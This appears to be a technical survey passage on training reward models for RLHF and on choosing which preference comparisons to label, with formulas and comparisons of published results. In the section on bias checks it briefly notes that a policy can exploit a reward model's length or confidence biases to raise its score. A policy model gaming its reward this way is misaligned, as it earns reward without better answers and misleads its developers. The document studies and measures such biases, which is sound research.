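**Regularisation.** Reward models often train on only hundreds or thousands of comparisons, which they can memorise. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons for each ensemble member, the same share that sampling with replacement leaves out on average. They then adjusted an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests memorisation, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong. Yuan and colleagues simply held out 10% of the comparisons and kept the version of the model with the lowest held-out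 loss.

An ensemble needs a different weight penalty, because pulling every member's weights towards zero also makes the members more alike. For two of its methods, *RewardUQ* instead pulls each member's weights towards their own random starting values.

**Normalisation.** Christiano and colleagues scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 for robotics and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let them keep the learning rate and exploration bonus they used with the real game score.

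Asghari and colleagues limit the signal their optimiser receives. The signal is the predicted probability that one response beats another, minus one half, so it always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A reward gap of 1 gives 0.23, and a gap of 10 gives just under 0.5, so one extreme score can't dominate an update. The scale of the rewards still matters, because doubling the gap from 1 to 2 raises the signal to 0.38.

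Some optimisers, such as GRPO, normalise the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. This removes the scale of the rewards and any constant added for that prompt. It also gives a group of nearly equal responses the same spread as a group with a clear winner, which can amplify noise.

**Rater error.** Assuming a 10% chance of a random answer changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. This matters most when an answer strongly contradicts the model's scores. Suppose the model scores A ten points above B and the person picks B. Without the error term, the loss is 10.0, and training pushes the scores together with a strength of almost 1, the maximum. With it, the loss is 3.0 and the strength is about 0.0008, so training in effect treats the answer as a mistake. The danger is that training will also discount a correct answer when the model's scores are badly wrong.

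The 10% is an assumption, and the right value depends on who answers. Asghari and colleagues' loss has no error term, which suits a simulated teacher that follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a more detailed approach, multiplying the reward gap by a reliability coefficient for each rater. Doubling every coefficient and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix either the average coefficient or the scale of the rewards.

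Filtering out suspicious answers helps only when there are many of them. In Yuan and colleagues' locomotion tests, the filtered per-step network scored ten points below PrefMMT on the original labels. When the researchers flipped a further 30% of the answers, the filtered network scored 59.8 and PrefMMT 57.0. On cleaner data, the filter seemed to discard close comparisons, which are informative. PrefMoE, which has no filter, kept 88% of its original score with the extra errors, while PrefMMT kept 74%.

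**Retraining or updating.** When new comparisons arrive, a developer can retrain the reward model from its initial weights on everything collected so far, or update the current model on only the new comparisons. Asghari and colleagues' periodic method retrains after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. Over eight rounds, the reward model processes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 rounds' worth of data, compared with eight for incremental updates. Retraining twice as often on the same comparisons would nearly double the 36.

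Refitting can also change the scale of the reward suddenly, so the KL coefficient may need retuning each time unless the developer normalises the output. Incremental updates change the scale more gradually, but each comparison affects the model only when it arrives. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues took a middle approach, training continuously on the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones kept enough weight as the policy moved to unfamiliar behaviour.

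### Checks before policy training

The first check is accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. The best possible accuracy depends on how consistent people are. If they choose the better response in a pair only 73% of the time, no model's expected accuracy on such pairs can exceed 73%. Small test sets also make the accuracy estimate imprecise. Holding out 10% of 2,000 comparisons leaves 200 for testing, and an accuracy of 70% on those has a margin of error of about six points.

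A reward model that agrees better with people doesn't guarantee a better policy. On the four tasks where another reward model led to a higher task score than PrefMMT, Zhao and colleagues compared the models' predictions with human answers on 50 new pairs. PrefMMT's predictions correlated better with the answers on all four, though 50 pairs is a small sample.

Calibration, the second check, is about whether the predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

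$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed}_m - \text{predicted}_m\big|$$

Calibration error can reveal a wrong reward scale that accuracy misses. In the earlier example of doubled rewards, the error would be 0.15 if people chose A 73% of the time. *RewardUQ* rejected any configuration with an expected calibration error above 0.05. The test should include each pair in both orders, because datasets usually list the preferred response first, and in that order the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin.

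The third check is for features that raise the score without making the response better. The best known is length. A correlation between length and score can mislead, because length may also be correlated with quality. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives an example from a model that estimates whether answers are correct. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those at the length limit, but accuracy fell almost as much, from 0.92 to 0.14. The bias was visible only when comparing answers with the same outcome, where the scores of correct answers still fell from 0.92 to 0.61 as length increased. Such a bias does little harm while people only read the scores, but a policy can easily exploit it by changing the length of its answers.

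In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models for length bias by varying the length of answers while holding correctness fixed. For each school maths question, they generated a short correct answer, a padded version of it, and an incorrect answer about as long as the short one. An unbiased model should score each correct version above the incorrect answer equally often. All five models showed a length bias. An older one favoured padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised padding so much that they sometimes scored the incorrect answer above the padded correct one.

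The same approach works for other features. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They reduced the biases involving length, hedging and answer position without retraining, by finding and removing the direction in the embedding that corresponds to each feature. This method worked poorly for flattery and for preferences about the writing style of particular models, which don't correspond to a single direction.

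Correcting one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a strong length penalty during policy training reduced the policy's accuracy and made its stated confidence higher and less reliable. RLHF without the penalty did not damage calibration. This may have happened because the reward model also gave higher scores to confident answers, so the policy became more confident once longer answers no longer increased its reward. Repeating the hedging test after correcting for length could reveal that preference before policy training begins.

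## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Thirty responses to one prompt make 435 possible pairs, and a label budget rarely covers more than one of them. Many comparisons would also add little information, because the reward model already predicts their outcomes correctly. A query selection rule scores each candidate pair and picks those with the highest scores. Ideally it would plan the whole sequence of questions and allow for every possible answer, but Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, that finding optimal queries is computationally intractable. Most rules therefore score each question as if it were the final one.

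Some of these rules are designed to learn the full reward function, and others to learn only enough of it to find the best behaviour or produce useful training data. This difference is the main reason two sensible rules can pick opposite pairs from the same pool.

### Uniform sampling, entropy and disagreement

Uniform sampling picks pairs at random. It needs no uncertainty estimate, it samples each kind of behaviour in proportion to how often it occurs in the pool, and many people can label the pairs at once. However, it uses up labels on pairs with obvious answers.

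Lee and colleagues describe the usual alternative. The system draws more pairs at random than it needs, scores each one for uncertainty, and asks about the highest-scoring ones. The simplest score is the entropy of the predicted preference:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p is the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B. Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, so this rule asks about the pairs that the reward model finds hardest to call. It needs only one reward model.

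However, a prediction of 0.5 can mean two things. The model may not have learned which behaviour is better, or it may have learned that they are equally good. In the second case the answer is a coin toss, and another label won't help much. Christiano and colleagues instead used ensemble disagreement, the variance of the members' predictions:

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2$$

Here p_k is the prediction of member k and p̄ is the average over the K members. Suppose three members make these predictions about three pairs:

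| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Entropy of the mean prediction (bits) | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Mean predicted reward gap | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy gives the second and third pairs the same score, although the members agree about the second and contradict one another about the third. Selecting by disagreement picks the third pair, while selecting by the largest mean gap picks the first, which entropy ranks last.

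Some rules measure the variance of the predicted reward gap instead, as the imitation library does by default. The two measures can differ a lot. If one member predicts a gap of 5 and another a gap of 9, the variance of the gap is 4, but both members are more than 99% sure which behaviour is better. Asking for this comparison would probably teach the reward model nothing about that.

### Volume removal and information gain

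Robotics researchers often keep a belief distribution over the reward's weights w, as APReL does, and each answer makes some weights less plausible. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose the query that removes the most volume from this distribution. The version of the rule in Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, is

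$$\max_{A,B}\ \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(A\succ B\mid w)\big],\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(B\succ A\mid w)\big]\Big\}$$

Taking the minimum scores each pair by the less informative of its two possible answers. If we treat the three ensemble members above as samples of w, the pairs score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the last two tie under volume removal, as they do under entropy. Sadigh and colleagues' method also constructs its own queries by searching the continuous space of trajectories that a simulated car could follow, rather than choosing from a fixed pool.

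In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identify a basic flaw in this objective. The two expectations always add up to 1, so no query can score above 0.5, and a query made of two identical trajectories reaches that maximum even though the answer teaches nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the search tends to stop at other, locally optimal queries. Even these can be nearly impossible to answer. For example, a robot learning how fast its user would like it to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

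Their alternative is to maximise the information that the answer is expected to give about w. In terms of the ensemble, this is

$$IG = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

The first term measures how uncertain the model is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the person would be if one of the candidate rewards were their real reward. A good question has a high first term and a low second term. In the example, information gain is 0 bits for the first two pairs and 0.35 bits for the third. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, and it also favours questions that people can answer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), simulated users gave fewer wrong answers under information gain than under volume removal, especially early on.

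Information gain also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's score, for example for the time it takes to answer, and prove that this greedy procedure should stop when the best remaining score is negative. With a penalty of 0.4 bits, the third pair in the example isn't worth asking about. Someone still has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of a person's time.

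These methods depend on a good starting belief. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to narrow the range of plausible rewards before making any queries. They then include a demonstration as a third option in each query and replace it whenever the person prefers a new trajectory, so every query has at least one reasonable behaviour.

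A full belief over the weights is practical for a handful of features but not for a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead trains the network on a few initial comparisons and records its parameters during training. It uses these records to find a small number of directions in which the parameters mostly move, then keeps a Gaussian belief over only those directions. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating such beliefs, revises it after every answer. The initial comparisons help determine the directions, and the belief can't represent uncertainty outside them, so those few comparisons have a disproportionate influence.

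### Learning only what affects behaviour

Choosing comparisons by information gain means trying to learn every detail of the reward. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this wastes questions, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Some of the questions will be about weights that affect only a few trajectories and so rarely change a decision.

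Their rule lets the designer choose a measure f of how alike two rewards are. It then picks the query Q after which the remaining plausible rewards should be most alike:

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]$$

Here q is the person's answer, and w and w′ are two draws from the belief updated on that answer. The measure f might compare how the two rewards rank a set of trajectories, or how well one predicts the choices of a person who holds the other. When all the plausible rewards rank the trajectories the same way, further questions add nothing, even if the weights are still uncertain.

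This is particularly useful when people compare behaviour in one setting and the reward will be used in another. For example, people might watch clips from a simulator while f compares rewards on a real robot's trajectories. The questions then focus on what matters for the robot. Information gain is the special case in which f is the log probability of the weights. But the rule requires the designer to know, before collecting any labels, which behaviours the reward will be used to evaluate.

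### Finding the best response

A designer who only wants the best trajectory needs even less information. Ellis and colleagues describe a rule by Wilde and co-workers that looks for two plausible rewards with very different best trajectories. If A is best under w_A and B is best under w_B, the rule maximises

$$P(w_A)\,P(w_B)\,\big[R_{w_A}(A) - R_{w_A}(B) + R_{w_B}(B) - R_{w_B}(A)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the total loss from acting on the wrong one of the two rewards. It is zero when both rewards lead to the same trajectory, however much their weights differ.

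For language models, researchers often treat selection as a dueling bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, and its regret is how much it loses compared with always choosing the best one. In the dueling version, it picks two options each time and learns only which one won. The rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested start with a lower and an upper bound for each response's reward, set at the ensemble's mean minus and plus a multiple c of its standard deviation. These give an optimistic and a pessimistic probability that response i beats response j:

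$$p^{+}_{ij} = \sigma(r^{+}_i - r^{-}_j), \qquad p^{-}_{ij} = \sigma(r^{-}_i - r^{+}_j)$$

- InfoMax picks the pair with the largest difference between p⁺ and p⁻, regardless of quality.
- Double Thompson Sampling draws a random score for each response from between its bounds and takes the highest. It then draws again until a different response comes out on top, and compares the two.
- MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of beating any other, then pairs it with the rival against which its p⁻ is lowest.

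The last two rules concentrate on responses that might be the best. That makes sense if real users read the responses, since poor ones serve them badly. But having a paid rater or a judge compare two poor responses costs the same as having them compare two good ones, so low regret has no value in itself when the aim is to build a dataset.

Exploration can also go wrong when both responses in a comparison come from the current policy. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse an algorithm that samples this way and adds a bonus to responses with uncertain rewards, measuring the uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline policy. In their example, three possible responses have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the baseline mostly writes the good response and the current policy almost never does, the algorithm keeps comparing the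 two bad responses, which never reduces the uncertainty that led the algorithm to favour them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, their proof implies at least a 16% chance that the policy stays well short of the best one for about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing every response with one from the reference policy fixes that case but fails if the reference policy is poor, because the new response then wins nearly every time. Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and one from the previous version, so the response used for comparison improves as the policy does.

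### Producing good training pairs

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for choosing pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. Both rules build on the Delta Learning Hypothesis, which holds that the difference between the two responses in a training pair matters more than how good either one is. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws one set of random scores and takes the highest-scoring response, then draws another set and takes the lowest-scoring one. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest p⁺, the most lopsided win the bounds allow.

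DeltaUCB's choice depends on c. In the three-pair example, suppose each member splits the reward gap evenly, so a gap of 2.2 means rewards of 1.1 and −1.1. With c = 1, the three pairs score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.86, and DeltaUCB picks the first. With c = 2, they score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.97, and it picks the third. A larger c makes it behave more like a disagreement rule.

The first pair may still be worth asking about, even though every ensemble member already agrees on the answer and its information gain is zero. Information gain measures what the selecting model would learn, but in this pipeline a different model learns from the pairs. Melikidze and colleagues train their final policies with DPO and their final reward models separately from the ensemble that picked the pairs. A pair the ensemble members agree on may still teach a policy to avoid the worse response, and a clear difference also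 makes the judge's answer more reliable. In the paper's DPO experiments, both gap rules did better than random selection and all three bandit rules did worse.

Simpler rules can also produce large gaps. One is to have the judge score all 30 responses and pair the best with the worst, but this requires 30 annotations per prompt instead of two. Another, called DeltaQwen, needs no annotations. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's response is better.

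### Coverage and batches

Labelers can't wait for the system to recompute its scores after every answer, so most pipelines ask for labels in batches. A batch of the ten highest-scoring pairs often contains ten versions of the same question, so the first answer makes the others redundant.

Coverage sampling spreads the queries out without considering uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' version chooses pairs to minimize the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen pair. Their hybrid rule first keeps the most uncertain candidates, then spreads the queries out among those. Coverage alone can waste labels on unusual pairs with obvious answers, and the hybrid rule's first step removes those pairs.

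Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 methods are also hybrids. From 500,000 sampled pairs, they keep the 200 with the highest scores and reduce these to a batch of ten. One method groups the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each. Another, successive elimination, finds the two pairs that are closest together, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. For two queries with scores q₁ and q₂ and a similarity s between 0 and 1, the weight of the set is typically

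$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

A pair of near-duplicate queries with a similarity of 0.9 gets only 19% of the weight it would have if the queries were unrelated. The formula combines quality and variety, but someone still has to define the distance between two queries, which is easy with three hand-coded features and much harder with two pages of text.

Choosing questions in batches takes more labels in total than choosing them one at a time, because the last question in a batch is chosen before the first is answered. The difference is probably smaller when a pipeline picks one pair for each prompt, as Melikidze and colleagues' does, since the prompts themselves provide variety.

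### What a rule needs from the other modules

A selection rule can only choose pairs from the candidate pool. Early in robot training, a policy that acts at random produces similar clips, and comparing them does little to improve the reward model. *PEBBLE* (2021) therefore first trains the policy, without human feedback, to visit as many different states as possible.

Gap rules depend heavily on the pool of responses. Melikidze and colleagues' 30 models come from 12 families and range from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so nearly every prompt has a strong response and a weak one. The gaps would probably be much smaller if one policy wrote every response. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies this more common case, using an online DPO pipeline that draws candidates from its own policy. Its rule filters first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the gap in reward. Such a pool already contains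 the kind of text the policy needs feedback on, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve. Choosing from a large pool can save labels, but writing 30 responses per prompt takes more computation.

The rules also need different kinds of uncertainty. Entropy needs one prediction per pair, while disagreement and information gain need each member's prediction for the pair. The bandit and gap rules use bounds on single responses, which can overstate the uncertainty about a pair. Suppose one member scores A at 5 and B at 4, and another scores them at 0 and −1. Both predict a gap of 1, so both give A a 73% chance of winning. But with c = 1, the separate bounds put that probability anywhere from 2% to more than 99%, and InfoMax would treat the pair as extremely uncertain. Melikidze and colleagues reduce this problem by penalising scores that drift from zero, as *RewardUQ* recommends. Anyone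 moving one of these rules to another reward model should check for a similar penalty.

### Choosing prompts and annotators

Some prompts are hardly worth labelling, whichever responses the rule picks. Different answers to "Are you an AI assistant?" are nearly interchangeable, while answers to a request for help with hacking range from refusal to full compliance. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this difference by sampling several responses y to each prompt x and scoring them with an existing reward model:

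$$\text{PVar}(x) = \text{Var}_{y,y'}\big[\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big]$$

The DPO gradient for a prompt provably can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. If a prompt has two responses with a reward gap of 0.1, its preference variance is about 0.0006. A gap of 2 gives 0.145, which raises the limit about sixfold if the constant stays the same. A low variance therefore rules out a large update, but a high variance doesn't guarantee a useful one. The measured variance also depends on the reward model and the starting policy, so it becomes less reliable as training changes the policy.

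A pipeline can also choose whom to ask. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun treats the choice of pair and annotator as one decision. If annotator j has reliability coefficient b_j, they prefer A with probability p = σ(b_j × gap), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. The Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an answer reveals about the gap, is then b_j² p(1−p).

| True reward gap | Annotator with reliability 1 | Annotator with reliability 2 |
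|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The more reliable annotator provides twice as much information about the close pair. This annotator almost always gives the same answer for the lopsided pair, which reveals little about how much better the preferred option is. It therefore makes sense to save the best annotators for close pairs.

Many models of annotator reliability assume a person is equally reliable on every topic, which is doubtful when a dataset contains both medical questions and poetry. They also treat disagreement as error. If annotators have different values, a rule that favours the "reliable" ones gives more weight to people whose preferences already fit the model.

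### What the theory guarantees

The oldest guarantees are for greedy selection. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove that greedily chosen questions provide at least 1 − ε times as much information as the best possible sequence, after log(1/ε) times as many questions. Guaranteeing 95% therefore takes about three times as many questions. The proof assumes a finite set of queries and ignores sampling error. Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 guarantee for batches also multiplies the number of questions by the batch size, because the proof assumes that only one query in each batch is useful. With batches of ten, guaranteeing 95% takes about thirty times as many questions. That guarantee is also for the volume removed rather than information, and a query comparing two identical trajectories maximises the volume removed.

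Another approach uses the statistical design of experiments. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison is more informative when the two responses differ more in those features and when the outcome is less predictable. D-optimal design picks the set of comparisons that maximises the determinant of the total information matrix, which reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any single pair.

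Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both designs look only at how wide a confidence interval is and ignore where it lies. If the reward gap for a pair is somewhere between 1 and 5, the winner is already clear. If the gap is between −0.2 and 0.3, the interval is much narrower but the winner is still unknown. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, which is the width of the interval on either side of the estimate minus the size of the estimated gap:

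$$\max_z\ \big\{D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|\big\}$$

Here z is the difference between the two responses' features, θ̂ is the estimated weights, and D(z) is the half-width of the interval. In an artificial problem with d independent pairs, where one pair has a gap of ε and the rest have a gap of 1, a G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

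Zhao and Jun prove their general result for a second, more complicated algorithm. It is the first bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, where earlier bounds covered only the worst case. The main term is

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda\ \max_z\ \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{|z^\top\theta^*|^2}$$

where λ is the share of labels that each pair receives and θ* the true weights. The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap per label, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. Halving the closest gap can therefore quadruple the number of labels. They also prove a lower limit for any method that always meets the same accuracy target, and ρ* is within a constant factor of it. The factor depends on the largest true gap in the pool. It is 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2, but about 19 for gaps up to 5 and 2,750 for gaps up to 10.

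The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The reward is linear in fixed features, and people's answers follow the assumed preference model exactly. A linear head on a frozen backbone could fit this description, but a reward model whose whole network is in training does not.
- The pool is fixed, and no pair in it is an exact tie.
- The designer knows a limit on how large the true gaps can be, which the algorithm needs for its warm-up phase.
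- The algorithm asks about its chosen pairs a second time at the end and fits the final model to the new answers alone, because the confidence bound doesn't hold for data that earlier answers helped to select.

The target is also stricter than most pipelines need. The algorithm tries to identify the better response in every pair, so it uses the most labels on near-ties, where choosing the wrong response reduces reward the least. A pair with a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 labels to resolve, and a mistake reduces reward by 0.01. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

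Li and Yan's guarantee does concern the policy. Their algorithm's total regret over T rounds grows as T to the power (β+1)/(β+2), or about T^0.52 when β is 0.1, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But they prove this for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses. A language model can write so many responses that the bound is almost no use for estimating how many comparisons the model would need.

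## Testing whether active selection saves labels

A selection rule saves labels if the pipeline reaches the same quality with fewer comparisons than it would with randomly chosen ones. Researchers either fix the label budget and compare quality, or fix the quality and count labels. The baseline is random selection, which is often hard to beat. Published gains range from large to negative, and two of the most detailed studies of language models, both from 2026, disagree about whether to label the comparisons the reward model is least sure about.

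### Robots and games

The 2017 system sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones its three reward models disagreed about most. To test this rule, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random choice. They ran each robotics task five times with 700 queries and each Atari game three times with 5,500, all answered by a simulated teacher. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the policy worse than choosing at random. They call their rule a crude approximation and suggest choosing queries by the expected value of the information they would provide.

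Clip length had a clearer effect in the same experiments. In the robotics tasks, the system would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well with single frames instead of clips.

Lee and colleagues found a more consistent benefit in a later test on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk. They compared six rules for selecting queries, with ten runs each and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. They scored each policy by its true reward, as a share of what a policy earns when trained directly on the true reward. Disagreement and entropy both beat uniform sampling. The coverage rules did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute, and the hybrid rules also did worse than plain disagreement and entropy.

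One simulated teacher in this study answered "equal" whenever two clips had similar true rewards. The uncertainty rules received more of these ties than the other rules but still produced better policies. A tie is a useful label because it trains the reward model to give similar scores to two clips whose ranking was uncertain.

Quadruped is only one of the benchmark's four tasks, so this result may not carry over to the rest. *LEMUR* (2026) also used simulated control tasks, and its entropy rule chose from a pool ten times larger than the number of queries. The rule gave a modest gain in reward over uniform sampling, which needs no uncertainty estimates or extra computation. Clip length mattered much more than which clips the rule picked. This fits the 2017 result on single frames, and suggests tuning clip length before building a selection rule for simulated control.

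### Choosing among 30 models' responses

The broadest comparison for language models comes from Melikidze and colleagues, who presented their ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. It processes about 60,000 prompts in batches of 64, with five steps for each batch:

1. Thirty open-weight models each write a response to every prompt. A random instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest adds variety.
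2. A reward model predicts a score and an uncertainty for each response. It has 20 small heads on a frozen 4-billion-parameter backbone.
3. The selection rule picks two responses to each prompt.
4. A judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, rates each of the two from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average wins.
5. The reward model trains on the new comparisons together with earlier ones.

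The researchers generated and rated all the responses in advance, so they could apply every selection rule to the same set. They used each rule's dataset to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

They tested how well the policies solved school maths problems (GSM8K), followed precise instructions (IFEval), avoided common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and pleased a judge (AlpacaEval 2). The starting model averaged 0.506 across the four. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, where the starting score was 0.290. Based on repeated runs, they treat differences below 0.008 on the policy average and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. The table also gives the judge's average ratings of the preferred and rejected responses in each dataset.

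| Selection rule | Ratings of preferred and rejected responses | Policy gain with DPO | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 and 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 and 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.9 and 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 and 4.7 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.8 and 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 and 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
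| Best against worst of 30 | 4.9 and 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 and 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For DPO, the two gap rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, gained more than twice as much as random choice, and all three bandit rules gained less than random choice. The ratings help explain why. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as intended, but paired them with other excellent responses, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. InfoMax mostly picked small, older models, because their quality varies and the reward model's predictions for them were uncertain. Its predictions were more certain for large recent models, which nearly always did well.

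The gap rules also needed far fewer labels. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these rules beat policies trained on all 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match reward models trained on the full dataset without active selection.

### How firm the gains are

Part of the active rules' advantage over random choice comes from tuning. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and used the benchmark scores to choose the best one, separately for DPO and for RewardBench 2. Random choice has no settings to tune. If all 12 combinations were equally good and run-to-run noise had a standard deviation of 0.025, the best would score about 0.04 above the true average by luck.

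Repeated runs suggest that active selection has little or no advantage for reward models. Over five random seeds, DRTS averaged +0.277 on RewardBench 2 with a standard deviation of 0.025, and DeltaUCB averaged +0.282, compared with +0.278 for random choice. The advantage with DPO holds up much better. DRTS averaged +0.114 and DeltaUCB +0.101, still more than double the gain from random choice.

AlpacaEval 2 also inflates the policy averages, because its scores change much more than the others do. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random choice and 0.016 for InfoMax. The order stays the same, but DRTS's lead over random choice shrinks from 0.081 to 0.047.

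The training algorithm makes a bigger difference. Melikidze and colleagues trained policies on the same datasets with IPO and SimPO, which also learn directly from preference pairs but use different losses.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
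| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Random choice did almost as well as the gap rules with SimPO. DRTS's lead of 0.015 equals one standard deviation between runs, and DeltaUCB's lead is smaller. With IPO, only DRTS had a clear lead. So a reader who saw only the DPO column would greatly overestimate how much selection helps when labels are plentiful. The gap rules still helped when labels were few, since they reached their best scores much sooner under all three algorithms.

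DeltaQwen had the highest gain with DPO but did worse than random choice with both other algorithms. Its reward model gained about a third as much as the one trained on random choices. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a lack of variety, because DeltaQwen always compares the same two models. A reward model could score well on such data by learning to recognise one model's style.

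When the policy was trained with IPO on the data InfoMax selected, its score on school maths fell from 76% to almost zero, whereas IPO on the random data improved maths scores. A selection rule can therefore make a working optimiser fail, even when the prompts and the judge stay the same.

### Choosing among the policy's own responses

Asghari and colleagues tested selection inside a complete training loop. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their measure was the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 other prompts. They compared four methods:

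| Method | Source of the responses | Updates | Pair to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | starting policy | after all the labels | two random samples |
| Periodic | policy from the last round | every 25,600 labels | two random samples |
| Online | current policy | every 64 labels | random pair out of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | current policy | every 64 labels | the pair out of 16 responses with the most ensemble disagreement |

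The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. This more than tenfold saving combines the effects of online collection, query choice and other changes to policy training, such as learning from the best- and worst-scoring of the 16 responses.

The comparison between the online and information-directed methods comes closest to isolating the effect of query choice. Both sample 16 responses from the current policy and update after every batch, but only the information-directed method uses uncertainty to pick the pair. It also has a larger reward head, though that made no difference to the other methods. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate win-rate curve for each method and conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided choice both bring enormous gains. However, they give a multiplier only for the two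 combined, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to better query choice alone. They report gains of two to five times in earlier work on active exploration, which used a narrower range of prompts.

With a budget of 20,000 labels, the periodic method collects exactly the same data as the offline method, because it doesn't retrain until it has 25,600. A fair test of periodic collection on a small budget would need much shorter rounds.

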